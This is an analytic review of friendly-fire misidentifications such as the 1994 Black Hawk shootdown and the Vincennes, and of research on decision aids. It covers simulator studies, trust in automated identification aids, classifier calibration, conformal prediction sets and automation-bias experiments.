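On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an American radar aircraft was supervising the airspace. The helicopters were using the wrong IFF code for the area, as Army crews there had done for a long time. The lead pilot flew past and mistook them for Hinds, Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used.

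The lead pilot then asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman radioed that he saw two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement. The wingman later testified that he had not identified them himself and had expected to see Hinds because his leader had called them Hinds. The visual check therefore relied on the leader's identification alone, even though two pilots took part.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, attributed the shootdown to "practical drift", in which each unit gradually replaces written procedures with habits that suit its own daily work. The habits cause no trouble until the units suddenly depend on one another, and each assumes the others are still following the rules.

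The Gettysburg fits this description closely. Watch officers had got used to resetting the faulty IFF without reporting it to the strike group, and the next watch assumed it was working. The explanation fits the Vincennes less well because some of its problems were new, including airline schedules that had reached the ships only five days earlier.

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the more pessimistic theory of normal accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that accidents were unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one step leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

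On 2 April 2003, an order to ready the Patriot launchers caused them to fire, which is a good example of tight coupling. But many of the faults in these cases were foreseeable. Tests before the war, for example, had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft.

Ding therefore looks for an earlier cause in how the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, engineers write the requirements, build the system and let users try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Jaffe recalls that RCA sent the Navy a specification for Aegis and then got a single meeting of a few hours to discuss it.

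Jaffe is recalling a dispute he lost, which is a reason for some caution. But government auditors examined Aegis testing before the shootdown, in interviews between September 1987 and March 1988. They found many shortcomings, and crews in the tests could often work out when and from where a threat would come.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that even experienced Patriot operators would have had too little time and information to override the computer, while Hawley puts much more weight on training. The battery that held fire on 2 April offers some support for both views, because its officers knew which flight data to check and had time to check it.

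Drift and bad design can explain why a mistake became more likely, but not why it happened on one ship rather than on others with the same problems. Many Aegis ships had the same displays as the Vincennes, and the IFF fault found on the Gettysburg existed across the fleet.

### The identifications nobody investigates

Investigators mostly study misidentifications. Suppose they find that crews expected an attack in nine out of ten of these cases. That would be important if only three in ten of the crews who identified aircraft correctly had expected one. If nine in ten of those crews had also expected an attack, expectation would not distinguish the mistakes from the successes.

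Air Force Times reports that a chart in the Gettysburg investigation shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces after October 2023. Crews must have been expecting missiles on many of those nights, yet they rarely fired at their own jets. A fair comparison would also need recordings from uneventful nights with the same equipment faults and warnings.

Occasionally a success attracts attention. In February 1991 Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, saw a radar contact that could have been a returning American A-6 jet or an Iraqi missile. He felt sure, correctly, that it was a missile, and ordered his crew to shoot it down, but he could not explain his certainty. Klein later suggested that Riley had noticed, without realising it, that the contact first appeared farther from the coast than an A-6 would have. If Riley had been wrong, his unexplained certainty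 would have looked like scenario fulfilment.

### Knowing how it ended

Investigators also know what the aircraft was before they ask how the crew should have identified it. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on how knowing an outcome affects judgement. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes how students read a passage of about 150 words on an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes.

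Students who read a passage without being told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Those whose passage ended with a sentence reporting that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across several events and groups of students, telling students that an outcome had occurred, even falsely, raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

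Asking people to ignore what they knew hardly helped. In another experiment, students who were told to answer as if they had not heard the outcome still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who had not heard it.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students read that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. They rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 out of 7 when they did not know the outcome and 5.78 when they believed the British had won. Someone who knows that flight 655 was an airliner will probably overrate the importance of its civilian code and its climb in the same way.

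The effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failed ones, including *Hindsight Bias*, a Brazilian study of 431 people. Both failed replications also examined symptoms of depression, so they may be related and perhaps should not count as separate results.

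Even if it applied in full, an average shift of about 11 points would not make a baffling situation look obvious. The shift is a reason to distrust an investigator's feeling that the crew should have known, but it does not invalidate a specific finding, such as a civilian code on the screen. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also points out that people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they have to learn, and are then surprised by later events.

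A separate problem is outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by its result, even when the person deciding could not have known what it would be. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient died.

A Patriot crew ignored fifteen apparent missiles on 3 April 2003 without bad consequences, probably because the missiles were not real. If one had been real, investigators could have criticised the crew for ignoring a direct warning, even though the crew would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

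### Who investigates, and what they publish

Most of the official investigators belonged to the organisation they were investigating. Ding notes that military boards usually consist of operators, who have reason to avoid implicating the senior officials who buy the equipment. He counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Navy's report on the Vincennes and none to RCA. The count shows that the investigators focused on the captain, though a report on his decision would be expected to mention him often.

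Investigators with an interest in the verdict are not always lenient. Vice Admiral Wikoff criticised himself when he signed the Gettysburg report, and Iran's investigators blamed Iran's own operator, although blaming one person can also protect his superiors. The critics have interests too. Rogers was defending his reputation, Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot years earlier, and Ding was testing his own theory on cases he had chosen.

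Redaction makes these explanations harder to check. The Navy removed many of the Gettysburg report's conclusions, along with the names and penalties, before publishing it. News outlets even differ on the wording of its main criticism of the captain. Most quote the investigators as calling his decision neither "reasonable" nor prudent, while TWZ quotes "responsible" instead of "reasonable".

### What recordings can settle

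Some explanations are still better supported than others. The Aegis tapes rule out the theory that the computer gave the crew a false altitude for flight 655. They also show that an operator looked up the airliner's old track number and got data on another aircraft, which nobody could have established from memory alone.

Dotterway used the tapes to argue that stress mattered less than the Navy's investigators believed. She put more weight on the lack of "negative feedback", meaning corrections that reach the people making a mistake in time to change what they do. What happened on the Sides gives this some support, because its crew had noticed the civilian code but the information never reached Rogers. But a tape can show only that a correction was available, not whether a busy officer would have believed it.

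Evidence recorded before an accident is especially valuable because the outcome cannot have influenced it. Examples include the Gettysburg's log of IFF failures and the auditors' interviews about Aegis.

If similar records show when the missile unit that shot down PS752 switched on its radar, Iran could resolve the dispute over the timing by publishing them.

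## Studies of military operators in simulators and laboratories

Unlike accident investigators, researchers with a simulator can give several crews the same aircraft to identify, change the display or the training, and count errors even in runs that end well. After the Vincennes shot down flight 655, the U.S. Navy set up a research programme of this kind, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which worked on displays and training through the 1990s.

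Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) studied how officers decide by analysing 14 real incidents on Aegis cruisers. The officers made 103 judgements about what was happening and 80 decisions about what to do. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that they reached about 87% of the judgements by matching events to a familiar pattern, and the rest by building a story that explained the facts. They compared several courses of action only 5% of the time, much as Klein's recognition-primed model predicts. Only 20 of the 80 decisions were meant to settle an incident. The others were meant to get more information, manage resources or move to a better position.

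The Navy's designers therefore concentrated on helping officers understand a situation, and left the choice of action to them.

### Six command pairs in a mock control room

The baseline experiment tested six pairs of active-duty officers using simulated versions of the displays already on ships. Each pair had a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's fight on the commanding officer's behalf. Other naval personnel played the supporting crew.

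After about an hour and a half of training on the consoles, each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts that deserved attention, and many more in the background. The researchers deliberately made the contacts ambiguous. An aircraft might approach without answering warnings because it was attacking, because the pilot wanted to harass the ship, or because it had no radio that could receive the warnings.

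Experienced officers did badly. Across the six pairs and four scenarios, Hutchins and colleagues counted an average of 14 "tactically significant" errors (range 9 to 22). They recorded an error when the officers lost track of the situation, broke the rules of engagement or failed to defend the ship against an aircraft close enough to attack it. The officers carried out only half of the actions the rules required. Three naval experts agreed closely on which runs had the most errors.

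Some of the mistakes resemble those made aboard the Vincennes. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending or the reverse, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of what they learned later.

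These officers were in no danger, so an overloaded memory may be enough to make someone mistake a climb for a descent. That gives some support to people who blame the Vincennes's displays rather than the crew's expectations. The support is limited because the researchers did not publish whether the slips mostly made aircraft look more hostile, as they would if expectations caused them.

Most of the errors were not misidentifications. Of the errors that involved losing track of the situation, 29% were incorrect warnings, often to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace, and 3% were incorrect engagements. There were two such engagements, both against Mirage fighters. In one, the officers had not identified the aircraft, and in the other they had not warned it or illuminated it with radar. Hutchins and colleagues note that firing may still have been the right decision.

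The experiment therefore measured how well officers followed procedure under a heavy workload. It was too small to measure how often they would shoot down an airliner, because even if no pair does so in 24 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

### A display that lists the evidence against

The TADMUS designers then built a prototype display to go beside the existing screens. One panel plotted a contact's height against its distance from the ship and replayed its path each time an officer selected it. Another showed which actions the rules called for and when. A later version added an arrow beside the height to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, a feature Admiral Crowe had asked for in 1988.

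The panel most relevant to identification was called "Basis for Assessment". An officer could choose an assessment of the contact (threat, non-threat or unknown) and see the evidence for and against it, the missing information and the assumptions needed to accept it. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. He could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

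For flight 655, a list built from what the Vincennes's crew believed or could have looked up might have read like this:

| Assessment: threat (F-14) | |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | It took off from an airfield with F-14s, sent a military code, is approaching and does not answer warnings |
| Evidence against | It is climbing, sends a civilian code and emits no attack radar |
| Missing | A visual sighting |
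| Assumptions | The military code came from this aircraft, and the F-14 carries a weapon that can hit a ship |

The first assumption is the most useful one, because it would have shown the officers exactly what to check. But Aegis had never matched the military code to the airliner, so a list that the computer drew up from its own data would have left the code out. Someone would have had to add it by hand, and the list would have shown where the code came from only if that person typed it in.

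Eight expert command teams tested an earlier version of the display. Each team worked through two scenarios with it and two without, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

Teams with the display named significantly more of the contacts that five independent experts had judged most important, both early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious. Teams with the display were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time telling each other basic sensor data. The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

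Whether the display improved communication about doubtful points is less clear. The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but in the detailed results the overall rate of clarifying messages did not differ with and without the display. Teams with the display asked fewer questions about speed, height and IFF, but slightly more about ambiguous orders. Morrison and colleagues thought the display had made officers more precise about which track they meant, so vague orders stood out.

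These results do not establish that the display prevents wrong shots. Crews defended the ship in time more often with it, which helps when the contact is hostile, but a display that made them readier to fire at everything would produce the same improvement. Distinguishing the two effects would require data on how often teams prepared to fire at harmless aircraft with and without the display. Warnings and radar illumination did not increase, which is mildly reassuring, but some of the experts doubted that these actions were a good measure, because a captain who understands the situation well may sensibly hold off on them.

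The evidence panel remains largely untested because the researchers could not measure each panel's effect separately. Officers spent more time on the panels in the upper half of the screen, which gave a quick view of a track. They said the evidence list helped when data conflicted and they had time to read it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. These are opinions, though from people who knew the job. The need for reading time is a serious limitation, because a captain with a minute left may not get as far as the assumptions.

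### Training teams to share a picture

Other TADMUS researchers tried to improve teamwork instead of the display. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analysed an experiment with twelve five-person teams at two naval schools. Some teams learned to recognise stress, help overloaded colleagues and pass on information before being asked. Others learned the same skills, and their tactical action officer also gave the team regular summaries of the situation. A control group had neither the training nor the summaries. Observers rated each team from 1 to 7 before and after the training, in one easier and one more stressful scenario each time.

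The trained teams improved more than the control teams in performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). The evidence is weaker than these p values suggest, because the analysis treats the scores from the two scenarios as 24 independent results, although they came from only twelve teams.

The ratings also differed between the schools. Even before the training, observers at one school gave the control teams low scores and the teams with the regular summaries high scores. Green, who had taken part in the experiment as a student, recommended using the same observers throughout and not telling them which teams had been trained.

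The level of stress had no significant effect on either score. The "high-stress" scenarios may not have been stressful enough, or the effect may have been too small to detect with twelve teams. In the baseline experiment, Hutchins and colleagues attributed many errors to workload, but they had no easy scenarios for comparison.

The regular summary may also be dangerous, because after it team members needed to report only what differed from their leader's assessment. This saves time if he is right. If he has wrongly announced an approaching F-14, the method works only if someone notices that the aircraft is climbing, realises that this conflicts with the summary and speaks up. On the Vincennes, one officer did suggest that the aircraft was commercial, without effect. Green's scores average many kinds of behaviour, so they cannot show whether training made teams faster to correct a wrong identity.

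*Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998), edited by Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, collects the programme's findings. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, cite it as evidence that the display and the training each improved performance. They also report that getting raters to agree adequately on the Air Defense Warfare Team Performance Index had been "a major challenge". Versions of this index supplied the performance scores in Green's analysis and the scores for defensive actions in the display experiment.

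Johnston and colleagues had redesigned the index and retrained the raters for a final experiment, which would compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. Delivering all the programme's training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so they chose the parts they considered most effective. The design could show whether the display and training together worked, but not which part was responsible. By June 1999 four teams had finished.

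### The cues that officers trust

The evidence list did not settle which evidence should come first. Officers had also complained that the computer's method for ranking threats was too simple. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* summarises a series of studies that tried to find out how experienced people rank threats. The participants were U.S. Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships.

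They used 18 cues in all, but usually only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers gave a cue more weight if people used it often and early. The six weightiest were, in order:

1. the country or place the aircraft came from
2. its IFF reply
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to an airline route
6. its radar emissions

Speed was on the longer list but not among the six, although it might have helped identify the tanker, flying at 300 knots, that the Gettysburg shot down.

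In the Vincennes case, the first three cues in this order all pointed to a fighter. The next two, altitude and the airline route, favoured an airliner, but the crew misreported the altitude and the display made the route look suspicious. That left only the lack of radar emissions to suggest an airliner, and it did make Captain Rogers wait.

The participants first guessed the type of aircraft, which gave them a "template" of expected values. An airliner, for example, should fly high and near an airway. They then checked the cues in a fairly fixed order and raised or lowered the threat rating. In the model that Liebhaber and Feher built from the results, a speed of 250 knots near a coast adds 0.2 to a threat rating on a seven-point scale, and 500 knots adds 1.8.

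When a cue did not fit, participants kept their first guess and fitted the new fact into it, and did not appear to switch to another template. In about 36% of such cases they explained the cue, either by suggesting another cause for the odd reading or by guessing what the pilot intended. One unexpected value among the six main cues often changed the threat rating, even if the overall pattern had hardly changed.

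So officers would change their minds about how dangerous an aircraft was, but not about what it was. Captain Carlson of the Sides reasoned in the same way when he accepted that the aircraft was an F-14 and still judged it harmless. This reasoning can lead to the right decision, but a crew that has started from "F-14" may see a slow climb only as odd behaviour for an F-14. The studies did not examine how people form a template, so they cannot explain why one crew starts from "fighter" and another from "airliner".

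Liebhaber and Feher turned the model into a computer program that rates threats. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, so they accounted for about half the variation. A correlation of that size with the published p value of 0.022 implies only about ten data points. More importantly, the program was compared with expert opinion, not with the true identity of the aircraft. If experts give too much weight to where an aircraft came from, a program that agrees with them will make the same mistake.

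Liebhaber and Feher's proposed display would list every cue, with bars on one side for those that raise the threat rating and on the other for those that lower it. The cues would appear in the order of importance that officers already give them, because people find a familiar order easier to use. They acknowledged that this order would not stop officers from relying on the first few cues, but hoped that the bars would show when those cues mattered little. They also cited experiments in which the order of evidence changed the judgements of both Navy and Patriot officers.

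The proposal does include a useful remedy for a problem from 1988. It would show all the track numbers that an aircraft has had.

### How "unknown" comes to mean "enemy"

Soldiers on the ground face a simpler version of the IFF problem. A combat identification aid on a rifle sends a coded signal to the person it is aimed at. If that person carries a working transponder with the right code, the aid shows "friend". Otherwise it shows "unknown", which covers enemies, civilians, and friends whose transponders have failed.

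People can easily read "unknown" as "enemy" because the aid has only two answers. "Friend" is nearly always right, so the other answer seems to mean the opposite. The aid also cannot answer "enemy", which would remind users that "unknown" means something else. In a battle, or in an experiment with many enemies, unknowns that people shoot at often do turn out to be enemies.

How often it is correct depends on the mix of people and on how many friends fail to answer. The table assumes that everyone is either a friend or an enemy and that enemies never send a valid reply. The figures are invented for illustration, except the ratio in the last row, which is the Defense Science Board's ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in Iraq in 2003.

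| Friends for each enemy | Friends who fail to answer | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 9 | 25% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 1.2% |

The aid in the last row is by far the most reliable at recognising friends, but its "unknown" label is almost no evidence that a contact is an enemy.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an identification aid's "unknown" label is. Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulated battle, with and without the aid. A figure labelled "unknown" was an enemy 67% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. Half of the participants were told these figures, and half had to work out the aid's reliability from experience.

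The informed participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when the aid's reliability changed. This was an improvement in what signal detection theory calls the criterion, so it does not imply that they became better at telling friends from enemies.

In the experiment, people's trust in the aid was also related to both how reliable they believed it was and how much they relied on it. But belief about reliability did not by itself correlate with reliance. A soldier may therefore know how reliable the aid is and still not use that knowledge when deciding whether to rely on it.

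In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson moved the reliability information onto the display. They showed it as either a pie chart or a mesh pattern, and either combined it with the target's identity or displayed it separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined display. This makes sense, because someone looking at a target has little reason to look elsewhere for a reminder that the label may be wrong.

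In both experiments, the researchers knew the correct percentage because they had set it, an advantage that real crews lack. The new watch on the Gettysburg did not even know that the IFF was faulty. A precise but outdated percentage on the screen could have made the missing reply more convincing.

### When people rely on an aid too little

Experiments by Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues show the opposite problem. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

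The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Learning why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when the aid did not deserve that trust. In earlier experiments with nearly 275 students (2002), the group also found that people tended to prefer their own judgement to the aid's.

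Dzindolet and her colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they remember its errors unusually well. This may help to explain why the Patriot crew ignored fifteen missile tracks the day after shooting down Lieutenant White, though the crew had a far stronger reason for distrust than study participants who had seen automation miss a few soldiers in photographs.

Hawley wanted Patriot crews to understand when their computer was likely to fail, but explaining a machine's errors in training carries a risk. Some of Dzindolet's students trusted an aid too much after they understood why it could fail. Having a reason for errors can make them seem less worrying. Hawley's aim is compatible with this result if the explanation must let people recognise a particular case in which the machine is likely to be wrong.

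### Confidence that changes from minute to minute

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots information about a decision aid's confidence in particular cases (*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*). The pilots' task was to fly in icy conditions. The aid used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help them detect ice and respond to it. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses, so a pilot who misidentifies the problem can make it worse.

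Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls, in which the aircraft loses lift. They also judged the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

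The last result is the most interesting for air defence, because the officers in the threat-assessment studies had held on to their first guess. A fall in confidence gives people a reason to reconsider before they have found the correct answer. Seeing how confidence has changed could also help them distinguish between an identity that has climbed steadily from 50% to 70% and one that has just dropped from 95% to 70%, which would look the same if only the current percentage were shown.

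But a pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft behave badly and may still have time to correct the mistake. A missile crew gets no such feedback before the missile hits, so the benefit may be much smaller for a decision that nobody can reverse. The display also helps only if the confidence it shows falls when the computer is wrong. If two Patriot radars cause the same false track, a computer that treats their reports as independent would show rising confidence.

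In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano describe future headsets for soldiers that would combine several sources of data, label a target as a threat or not, and show how uncertain the algorithm is. The label has no "unknown" category, so soldiers would have to rely on the uncertainty estimate to tell when a target is unidentified. The label also creates a new risk of counting evidence twice, because a soldier who sees a suspicious movement may not know that the algorithm has already included it.

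### What a simulator cannot reproduce

Participants in these experiments who held fire to wait for more evidence risked only a bad score, whereas the Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them. Fear might narrow people's attention, make them fire earlier or make them more careful, but the experiments cannot measure the size of each effect.

Threats were also much too common in the experiments. A TADMUS scenario presented a contact worth attention about every two minutes, and the participants knew that something was going to happen, whereas Patriot crews waited for days among friendly aircraft. After a thousand harmless tracks, an operator may miss the first real threat, or may be so used to a quiet screen that the first missile symbol causes panic. Half-hour sessions cannot test either possibility, or show what happens after nine hours on duty or when a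 new watch takes over from people who know about a fault.

The studies of military officers had realistic tasks but very few teams. Laboratory experiments can measure reliance on an aid more exactly, but Dzindolet's participants were students, who had not learned any army's habits about when to trust a machine. The two kinds of study also measured different things. TADMUS scored how well teams followed the rules of engagement, and the rifle experiments measured decisions to shoot at targets drawn from a known mix of friends and enemies.

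The air-defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted preferred threat ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" to numerical ones, which they thought implied too much precision. Participants in the rifle experiment, however, made better decisions when told a percentage. The officers may be right about threat ratings, which are partly a matter of opinion, but a percentage may still be the best way to express how often an "unknown" has been an enemy. The disagreement is hard to settle because none of these studies tested both formats on the same officers with the same aircraft.

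## Experiments on showing AI uncertainty to people with little time

In the rifle experiments, the researchers chose how often the aid would be right, so they could give people a correct percentage. A learned classifier produces its own percentage for every contact, and that number is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. People with only a few seconds may not use the number well even when it is accurate.

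### From a score to a probability

Many learned classifiers are neural networks. Such a network takes in measurements, such as an aircraft's speed and height, and computes one raw number for each identity on its list. A formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into scores that add up to 100%:

score for one identity = e^(its raw number) ÷ sum of e^(raw number) over all identities

Suppose the raw numbers for a contact are 4 for "fighter", 2 for "airliner" and 1 for "drone". The scores are then about 84%, 11% and 4%.

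These scores look like probabilities, but their size depends partly on how the network was trained. Training adjusts the network to give high scores to the correct identities in a set of examples. Even after it labels nearly all the examples correctly, larger raw numbers still improve its results on them. If training doubled the three numbers to 8, 4 and 2, the score for "fighter" would rise from 84% to 98% without any new evidence about the aircraft. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) call such scores heuristic at best, because modern networks do not produce calibrated scores by themselves.

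To measure calibration, engineers run the classifier on contacts whose identity they know, group the results by score, and count the correct labels in each group.

| Score of the chosen label | Contacts | Average score | Labels that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Over 90% | 500 | 97% | 85% | 12 points |

The average gap weighted by the number of contacts, called the expected calibration error, is 8.8 points. A crew that took the highest scores literally would expect 3 wrong labels in every 100 but get 15.

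A common fix is to divide all the raw numbers by a constant, chosen so that the scores match how often the classifier is right on fresh examples. Dividing by 2 would lower the invented contact's score for "fighter" from 84% to 63%. The identities stay in the same order, so the classifier gets no better at telling a fighter from an airliner.

Recalibration also holds only for the base rate in the test. If half the aircraft in the test were attackers, a 90% score for "attacker" might be right 90% of the time. The same score would be right only about 0.9% of the time where one aircraft in 1,000 is an attacker.

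### Inputs unlike the training data

Softmax scores always add up to 100%, so a classifier with no category for a new kind of drone divides the whole 100% among the identities on its list. Farrell complained of the same problem with the two doctors and the stroke.

A classifier may give a very high score to one of the identities it was trained on, even when the object is something else. For example, a simple classifier might be trained only on airliners and fighters, with a raw output for "fighter" that rises steadily with speed. Given a ballistic missile flying several times faster than any fighter, it will answer "fighter" at almost 100%, because the calculation doesn't account for the lack of training examples anywhere near that speed.

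*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment with pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples. The researchers trained a network to find tumour cells in one collection of breast-cancer images, then used it mostly on images from other collections. It was highly accurate on about half of them and made many errors on the rest. The researchers kept these errors to see how experts reacted to realistic mistakes.

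Calibrating such a network on more images from the first collection would not have solved the problem, because the corrected scores would be reliable only for images like those.

### A list of identities instead of a label

A prediction set lists every identity that the classifier cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Cresswell and colleagues used in their study. For aircraft it would work like this:

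1. Engineers collect contacts of known identity that they did not use in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each contact, they subtract the score of the true identity from 1. A large result means that the true identity got a low score.
3. For an error rate of 10%, they sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.93.
4. For a new contact, the system lists every identity whose result is below 0.93, which means every identity with a score above 7%.

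The invented contact scored 84% for "fighter", 11% for "airliner" and 4% for "drone", so its set is "fighter or airliner". If commanders accepted an error rate of 20%, the engineers would use the 80th smallest result instead. If that result were 0.80, an identity would need a score above 20%, and the set would shrink to "fighter" even though the evidence about the aircraft had not changed.

The method works even if the scores are not calibrated, because the third step accounts for how low the true identity's score tends to be. The set will include the true identity at least 90% of the time, as long as the new contacts come from the same mix as the 99 known ones. Unfamiliar inputs, such as a new type of drone or contacts from a different war, break that condition, so the 90% rate is no longer guaranteed.

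The 90% is also an average over all contacts. If one contact in 50 is an attacker, the sets could leave out "attacker" every time one appeared and still contain the true identity 98% of the time. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025), which deals with rare categories, therefore calculates the success rate separately for each category.

It also models two extreme users. One is an expert who always finds the right answer if it is in the set, so a longer set does no harm. The other picks from the set at random, so if it has four entries and one is correct, this user is right only a quarter of the time. A crew with a minute and a good radar picture may be close to the expert, but a crew with five seconds is probably closer to the user who picks at random.

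The list also doesn't show how the scores differ. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes people who treat every entry in the set as equally likely and everything else as impossible. For the invented contact, such a person would give an airliner a 50% chance, although its score was 11%. That estimate could be better than the scores if the 84% for "fighter" was badly inflated, but otherwise the person loses useful information.

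Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets on online volunteers, who had to recognise objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of name in sentences. Some volunteers had no help, some always saw the classifier's three best answers, and the rest saw a prediction set, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 entries. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

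In all three tasks, volunteers were more accurate with prediction sets than with the fixed lists of three. Prediction sets did not make them consistently faster than people without help. There was no deadline, although the volunteers had a financial reason to finish quickly. No group saw only the single best answer, which is what an identity label normally gives a crew.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared prediction sets with a single answer and a fixed list in a large online experiment. On easy images, prediction sets were no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse. They offered some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the set was small. This is encouraging, but the mathematical guarantee may not hold for those images.

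### Aircraft identification by 9,000 volunteers

The largest experiment on a task like air defence tested how people respond to advice, without showing them a classifier's score. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

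Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did five easier and five harder rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft.

Advice came only after the participant had answered. The researchers varied it in three ways:

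- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it.
- The advice was right or wrong.

Participants could then change their answer. In a ninth condition, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants who got advice changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for people near the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

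The curve is plausible, but its top end is less certain because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible, so switching is not the same as automation bias. Participants had good reason to want advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice aircraft, when guessing would give 2.5.

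The share of changes that helped is a better measure. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with the least AI background improved their answers in about half of the relevant changes they made after AI advice, and those with the most did so in nearly 70%.

The description of the adviser had surprisingly little effect. Telling people that an algorithm had been extensively tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points. The description mattered more to people who already trusted AI, while those who distrusted it paid little attention to the testing.

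### The same task at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that soldiers who identify aircraft differ from the general public on this task, although Horowitz and Kahn had argued that they should not differ much. The study compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

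In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, counting rounds with right and wrong advice together. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

Cadets also responded more than the young members of the public to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

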